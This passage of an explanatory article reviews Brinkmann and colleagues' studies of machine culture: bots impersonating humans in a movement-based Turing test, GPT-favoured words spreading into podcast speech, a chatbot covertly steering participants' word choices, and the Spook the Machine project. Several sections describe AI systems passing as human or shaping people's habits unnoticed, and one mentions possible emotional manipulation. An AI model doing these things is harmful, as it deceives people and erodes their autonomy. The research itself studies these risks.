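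The larger limitation is that the team built the task to meet its own three conditions. The experiment shows that people can keep a machine's discovery when all three hold, but not how often they hold elsewhere. The researchers had also removed the roughly 9 percent of networks in which short-sighted play beat a simple rule of seeking losses. Outside the laboratory, many early losses never pay off, so avoiding them may be right. The researchers acknowledge in the preprint that machine-induced cultural shifts may occur only in "a relatively narrow range of conditions". The press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development describes the beginning of an "age of machine culture", a broader claim than one specially designed game can establish.

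Brinkmann and colleagues also warn that adopting machine strategies could raise concerns about human autonomy and creativity and undermine human knowledge. People may have left some strategies unexplored for good reasons, such as ethics. In the press release, co-author Thomas Eisenmann emphasizes the benefits. He argues that if machine discoveries are "comprehensible", they can "empower people to develop new skills" and preserve them over time.

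The experiment gives Eisenmann's view some support. Participants applied the rule to new networks after the machines were gone, so they did not depend on a machine for each answer. However, most did not describe the rule in writing, and they chose whom to copy by score alone. A strategy that scored well but harmed someone outside the game could have spread in the same way. Whether people gain a skill or merely follow a successful example therefore depends on how well they understand what they copy and whether the score measures what they care about.

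### Imitation that disrupts shared conventions

Machines can also prevent people from building a shared habit. In the 2022 interview with Empirica, Brinkmann said his next study would examine how people distinguish themselves from bots. He argued that people and machines interact mostly online, which is one reason he favors virtual laboratories. *Machine Impostors Can Avoid Human Detection* (Müller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting experiment, a version of the Turing test. In that test, a person tries to tell a machine from a human, usually through written conversation, but this version allowed only movement.

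The 200 participants worked in pairs. Each moved an orange square around a small area and saw the other player as a blue circle. The circle was their human partner in 24 of the 48 rounds and a bot in the other 24. After 20 seconds, they had to say which it was, and then they learned the answer. A correct guess by either partner earned money for both, so each had a reason to make it obvious that they were human.

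Participants could do this through a convention, an arbitrary signal that works because both partners expect it. A pair might agree, without speaking, that humans go to a corner or move in a circle. The bots replayed recorded human movements and could not respond. The recordings came from strangers in an earlier session for half of the pairs, and from the participant's own partner a few rounds before for the other half, so in those pairs a bot could soon repeat a signal that had just worked.

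Participants identified 87.4 percent of their partners correctly when the bots copied strangers, and 60.0 percent when the bots copied their own partner. Guessing would have given 50 percent. In the first condition, 48 of the 50 pairs did better than chance, compared with 22 of 50 in the second.

The evidence that conventions broke down is less uniform. Müller and colleagues measured how consistently players repeated the places they went and the order of their moves. When bots copied the partner, players became less consistent over time in where they went, as expected. But the order of their moves became somewhat more consistent, though less so than in the other condition. Among the pairs that beat chance, the two conditions differed meaningfully only in how consistent players were in where they went.

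Players who could not rely on a fixed signal could still react to each other, for example by following or copying the other's movements. Contrary to the team's prediction, this did not improve accuracy overall. In a later, exploratory analysis, it did help when the bots copied the partner and the player was facing a human. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development concludes that such back-and-forth should remain a powerful way to detect impostors, but this works only for bots that cannot respond. Müller and colleagues think it should be possible to build a bot that responds, at least for this simple task, and that people would most likely be unable to beat it.

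## Chatbot words in speech, frightened machines and generated art

In Brinkmann's transmission experiments, the researchers know which strategies came from a machine. This is much harder to establish outside the laboratory, because people who take an idea from a chatbot usually leave no record of it. But early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words so heavily that researchers could look for the same words in human speech.

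Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, tested whether people had picked up these words. Brinkmann shares equal credit with Yakura and Lopez-Lopez. Hiromu Yakura got the idea after noticing a new personal habit of saying "delve", according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT Is Changing the Words We Use in Conversation*. The version that made the news in July 2025 used more than 360,000 YouTube videos and 771,000 podcast episodes. The latest version has data up to April 2026, a stricter filter for unscripted speech and a new experiment. It is a preprint with no journal listed.

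### How the team traced GPT words

The team first asked GPT models to polish, improve or clarify texts that people had written, including scientific abstracts, emails, student essays and Wikipedia articles. GPT words are those the models added unusually often. Each word's score compares the share of edited texts that contain it (p_G) with the share of originals that do (p_H):

GPT score = ln[p_G / (1 − p_G)] − ln[p_H / (1 − p_H)]

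For example, a word found in 1 percent of the originals and 20 percent of the edited texts would score about 3.2. "Delve" scored above 4, the highest of any word. In one set of abstracts, the odds that "delve" appeared were about 380 times as high after GPT-3.5-turbo edited them.

Words go in and out of fashion, so a rise in "delve" after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would prove little by itself. The team therefore estimated how often people would have said it without ChatGPT. They used what economists call a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of other words whose use had followed nearly the same path over the previous six years. The words with the most weight for "delve" were "arc", "dose", "convey", "trauma" and "Mars".

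Scientific American described the controls as mixtures of synonyms, such as "examine" and "explore". In the latest version, the team excluded the 20 words closest in meaning to each GPT word. If people said "delve" instead of "explore", then "explore" would become rarer, and comparing the two would exaggerate the effect. The team also limited the mixture to words that GPT models neither favored nor avoided.

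### The rise and fall of "delve"

The main results come from 824,634 podcast episodes. The figures below show the share of episodes containing "delve" relative to the synthetic control, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Podcast category | 13–18 months after ChatGPT's release | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (22 to 63) | −15% (−35 to 8) |
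| Education | +32% (−5 to 75) | −11% (−40 to 31) |
| Business | +31% (0 to 67) | −30% (−50 to 3) |
| All-category sample | +9% (−15 to 32) | −35% (−57 to −7) |
| Sports | −7% (−40 to 41) | −38% (−68 to 13) |

The early rise is clear in science and technology but weaker or absent elsewhere. Gizmodo's *Humans Are Starting to Talk More Like ChatGPT, Study Claims* objected that much of the 2025 version's data came from academic sources, which left the effect on casual speech uncertain. The newer figures for sports and the all-category sample support that caution.

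Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell. OpenAI had just made a newer model, GPT-4o, free, and "delve" was becoming widely known as a sign of AI writing. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid the word and that OpenAI changed its models. The avoidance probably came first, because GPT-4o still multiplied the odds of "delve" by about 40. GPT-5, released in 2025, used the word less than people did.

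According to Gizmodo, Brinkmann told The Verge that "delve" was "only the tip of the iceberg". The data on other words partly support this. Of the 36 words in the top 1 percent of GPT scores, 28 became more common relative to their controls in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them by a statistically credible amount. The other eight became less common, two of them by a credible amount. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed more common than their controls. To check the timing, the team repeated the analysis with 28 earlier dates in place of ChatGPT's release and found no comparable change.

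James Evans, who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that counting words was the right method for now, but the differences would become harder to see as models matured. This has already happened to some extent. GPT-5 no longer overuses most of the signature words, so researchers could not easily repeat the study with a current model.

### Scripts, and what people learn from a chatbot

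Speakers may have been reading out scripts written by AI, and so saying GPT words without having learned them. This objection applies to the YouTube data, which consist of academic talks. It also applies to a related finding by Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024). *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* reports that words such as "significant" had become more common in presentations at machine-learning conferences.

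Yakura and colleagues kept only podcast episodes with at least two speakers and several exchanges between them. Three assistants then rated 399 episodes by listening for hesitations, repetitions and corrections, which are rare when people read aloud. The team trained a program on these ratings to judge the remaining episodes, and the program was right about 90 percent of the time.

This answers much of the objection, but not all of it. If a tenth of the remaining episodes were scripted after all, and had originally used "delve" as often as the others, its use in them would have to rise more than fivefold to explain the whole 44 percent increase. That is a large rise, but GPT-3.5 overused the word to an extreme degree. A speaker may also have picked up "delve" from notes, an AI-written article or another person, and the podcast data do not show which.

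In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) also used unscripted conversation to avoid the problem. They collected 22.1 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts, with equal numbers of episodes from before and after 2022 for each show. The 20 AI-associated words in their sample became moderately more common overall, and "surpass" and "boast" more than doubled in frequency, while 87 synonyms showed no clear change.

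"Delve" rose by 47 percent in Anderson and colleagues' podcasts, close to the 44 percent in the larger study, but the increase was not statistically significant. The word appeared only about 50 times after 2022, compared with 30 before. The two studies disagree more seriously about "crucial", which became significantly rarer in the podcasts but rose relative to its control in Yakura and colleagues' study. The measures differ, since one study compared raw frequencies and the other estimated what would have happened without ChatGPT. Still, it is too early to list individual words whose use AI has changed.

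Anderson and colleagues draw no conclusion about the cause. Many of these words were already becoming more popular before ChatGPT, which may have amplified the trend. "Align" could have spread simply because people were discussing how to align AI with human values.

The new experiment by Yakura, Brinkmann and their colleagues tests causation more directly. In it, 496 participants played a guessing game in which a chatbot described one of six pictures. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to use one word from each of nine pairs, such as "mug" instead of "cup", with the word chosen at random for each participant. After 12 rounds and three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

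The random assignment makes this strong evidence that a chatbot can influence which familiar words people say next. It is weaker evidence of lasting change, because the delay was only three minutes and participants were describing the new pictures for a future player of the same game, which gave them some reason to keep using labels that had worked. The team considers the effect similar in size to those in studies of conversation between people, but the experiment had no human partner for comparison.

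Brinkmann's own explanation, given to Scientific American, is that people are "more likely to copy what someone else is doing" if they see that person as "knowledgeable or important". This is a well-known idea in research on social learning, and it would explain why a chatbot that sounds educated has influence. But neither the podcast analysis nor the experiment tested it. Participants adopted "mug" even though it is no more impressive than "cup", so repetition alone may be enough. The latest version of the paper argues that people's usual ways of judging a source may have little effect on what they take from chatbots.

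Participants in the 2026 transmission experiment could earn money by choosing a good strategy to copy, but people gain little from picking up a word like "delve". If people absorb habits from chatbots without noticing, they have less chance to reject the bad ones. Yakura and colleagues have so far shown this kind of spread only for words, but they ask which other associations and patterns of thought might spread the same way as people use chatbots for education and therapy.

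They also built a simple computer model of 2,000 speakers to study the influence of a single source that talks to many people. The source spread its preferred word much further than an ordinary speaker with an equally fixed preference did, and the word reached speakers who had no direct contact with the source. In the model, the source's preference never changes and speakers never find a word embarrassing, though both happened with "delve".

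### Spook the Machine

The Center opened the website *Spook the Machine* for Halloween 2024 and invited the public to frighten AI characters with pictures. People produced the new ideas and a machine selected which ones to keep for others to see, reversing the usual roles in Brinkmann's research.

In *Spook the Machine*, Brinkmann, Yakura and colleagues (2026) report on 18 days of play. Each character, which the researchers call a machine, began with one of four invented phobias: losing data, losing the network connection, being watched, or becoming emotionally attached to humans. Visitors chose a machine and either uploaded a picture or typed a description from which an image generator made one. OpenAI's GPT-4o interpreted the picture and, playing the machine with its phobia, rated how frightening the picture was from 0 to 100. The program adjusted this rating using the scores of similar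 earlier pictures. Pictures that scored high enough entered the machine's public gallery, where later visitors could learn from them.

The 832 participants made 15,719 pictures for 89 machines. Only 7,650 received a score, because people often generated a new picture or left before submitting the old one. Some participants relied on ordinary horror, such as monsters and nuclear disasters, but many tried to imagine what would trouble a computer. They showed burning server rooms to machines afraid of losing data and unplugged cables to those afraid of losing the network. Fear of attachment was the hardest to trigger, perhaps because it is difficult to show in a picture.

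The researchers varied two features of the machines and tested all four combinations. Some machines rewarded only frightening pictures, while others also rewarded unfamiliar ones. Separately, some reacted in a neutral tone and others with strong emotion, to the point of begging for mercy.

Visitors' descriptions became increasingly predictable from earlier ones when the machines rewarded fright alone, but not when they also rewarded novelty. The difference appeared only after about 30 descriptions, as would be expected if it built up through the gallery. Average fright ratings were practically the same under both rules, but rewarding novelty made repeated success harder. On their first attempt, visitors succeeded 38 percent of the time with machines that rewarded novelty and 32 percent with the others. By the fifth attempt, the figures were 32 and 40 percent.

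The measure of predictability compares the wording of descriptions, so a visitor who described the same burning server room in new words could look original. Brinkmann and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether people explored more deeply or only repeated themselves less.

The machine's emotional reactions changed how people played but not how well they did. After a failed attempt, visitors took a median of 70 seconds to try again with an emotional machine and 64 seconds with a neutral one. Visitors with an emotional machine also moved faster toward the kinds of pictures already in the gallery. Fright ratings, success rates and the number of pictures were about the same with both machines.

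The extra six seconds are hard to interpret. Emotional replies were about five words longer, which may explain part of the delay, but five words take only a second or two to read. The researchers did not check whether visitors found these replies more emotional. They also switched a machine's tone for any visitor who had frightened it five times, which mixed the effect of tone with the effect of success.

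A larger problem is that GPT-4o scored every picture, and no human ratings were available to check its scores against. The finding that emotion left creative output unchanged therefore means mainly that GPT-4o's scores stayed the same. People might have seen a difference, especially those from cultures whose ideas of a frightening image are less common in the model's training data.

Visitors came through coverage in *Der Spiegel* and *Tagesspiegel* and a front-page appearance on Hacker News, a technology forum. They were probably more curious about AI than most people, and the site collected no information on age or background. They chose which machines to play with, so the groups may have differed from the start. Machines with the same phobia developed recognizably different collections, which suggests that visitors built on what they saw. But the study had no version without a gallery,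 and the researchers could not confirm that anyone had looked at the gallery before submitting a picture.

"Even though machines don't have emotions, they can be trained to display them", Brinkmann said in the Max Planck Society's *Can we scare AI?* when the project opened, adding that this made communication with people more effective. The display of fear in this project did not require special training. The team prompted GPT-4o to react in a certain way, according to *Spook the Machine* on Rahwan's website, rahwan.me.

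The experiment gives limited support to the second half of Brinkmann's statement. Visitors seem to have learned faster from the gallery when a machine pleaded with them, but they were no better at frightening the machine. He also wondered whether emotional weaknesses might change how people relate to machines. The study recorded what visitors did but not whether they felt pity or guilt, so its results cannot settle that question.

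### Art from unlikely combinations

Brinkmann's work on generated art is about variation. AlphaGo found moves that people had overlooked, but art has no final score to guide a machine toward something better. An image generator trained on human pictures also tends to repeat familiar combinations.

In *Alien Recombination* (2024), Hernandez, Brinkmann and colleagues looked for combinations of concepts that would make sense in a painting but that no artist was likely to think of. They reduced each work in WikiArt, a large online collection, to ten concepts, including its style. They trained two small language models, one on which concepts appear together in the same artwork and the other on which appear anywhere in the same artist's work. Their program then chose combinations that the first model rated as plausible and the second rated as unlikely.

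Making the first model more random produced many combinations that no single painting contained. But even at a very high randomness setting, more than half of them used only concepts that a single artist had already used, though in different works. The two-model method found combinations outside every artist's repertoire more often. GPT-4 also rated the resulting pictures as more novel than those from a random choice, though no people rated them. Hernandez and colleagues call such combinations "cognitively unavailable" to artists, which is too strong because a painter may have thought of an idea and rejected it as bad.

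Artiles, Yakura and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Alien Sampler*, developed the method further and tested it with human judges. Brinkmann is third of nine authors. Their program generated 256 candidates at a time, ranked them with both models, and gave each a score:

score = 0.15 × (256 − coherence rank) − 0.85 × (256 − familiarity rank)

A low rank number means a likely combination. A candidate ranked first on both lists would score −178.5, while one ranked 10th for coherence and 200th for familiarity would score −10.7 and win. A large gain in strangeness can therefore outweigh a small loss of coherence.

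Sixteen art students, GPT-4o, a random selector and the new program each chose concepts for 160 pictures. One hundred people then compared the pictures in pairs, half judging originality and half judging harmony. On harmony, the program and the students did about equally well, and both beat GPT-4o. On originality, the students, the program and GPT-4o did not differ significantly, although the abstract describes the program as better than GPT-4o overall. The program had a clearer advantage over GPT-4o in variety. GPT-4o reused 59 percent of its concepts from one run to another, while the program and the students reused far fewer. Artiles and colleagues note that WikiArt mostly reflects a Western view of art history, so a combination that the program treats as unusual may be ordinary elsewhere.

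In both studies, the machine produced something unusual, but nobody tested whether artists would adopt it. In the terms of Brinkmann's transmission experiments, the pictures are new variants that have not yet spread.

The third art study, *Expertise Elevates AI Usage* (Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues, 2025), tested whether skill still matters when a machine makes the image. It compared 50 professional artists with laypeople of similar backgrounds. Both groups used the same image generator to copy pictures and to come up with new ideas. The artists made more accurate copies and had more divergent ideas, so some of their skill carried over to a tool that requires no drawing. GPT-4o copied about as well as the artists and did slightly better than their average on the creative task, but never better than the best people. Brinkmann is the fourth of six authors.

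### Statements on AI risk and governance

Brinkmann's press remarks on chatbot words and machine emotion concern culture and human behavior, and do not address regulation or catastrophic risk. Some of his joint papers do touch on safety and governance. In the speech study, he and his co-authors worry that a few large AI companies could gain hidden influence over culture, and ask who will control machines' influence on people. In the ethics statement of the paper on *Spook the Machine*, they warn that others could use similar systems for emotional profiling or manipulation. They recommend transparency and independent bias audits, and urge that such systems and their data be used to support human creativity and help reduce "future risks of misalignment", rather than to encourage people to believe that machines have feelings.
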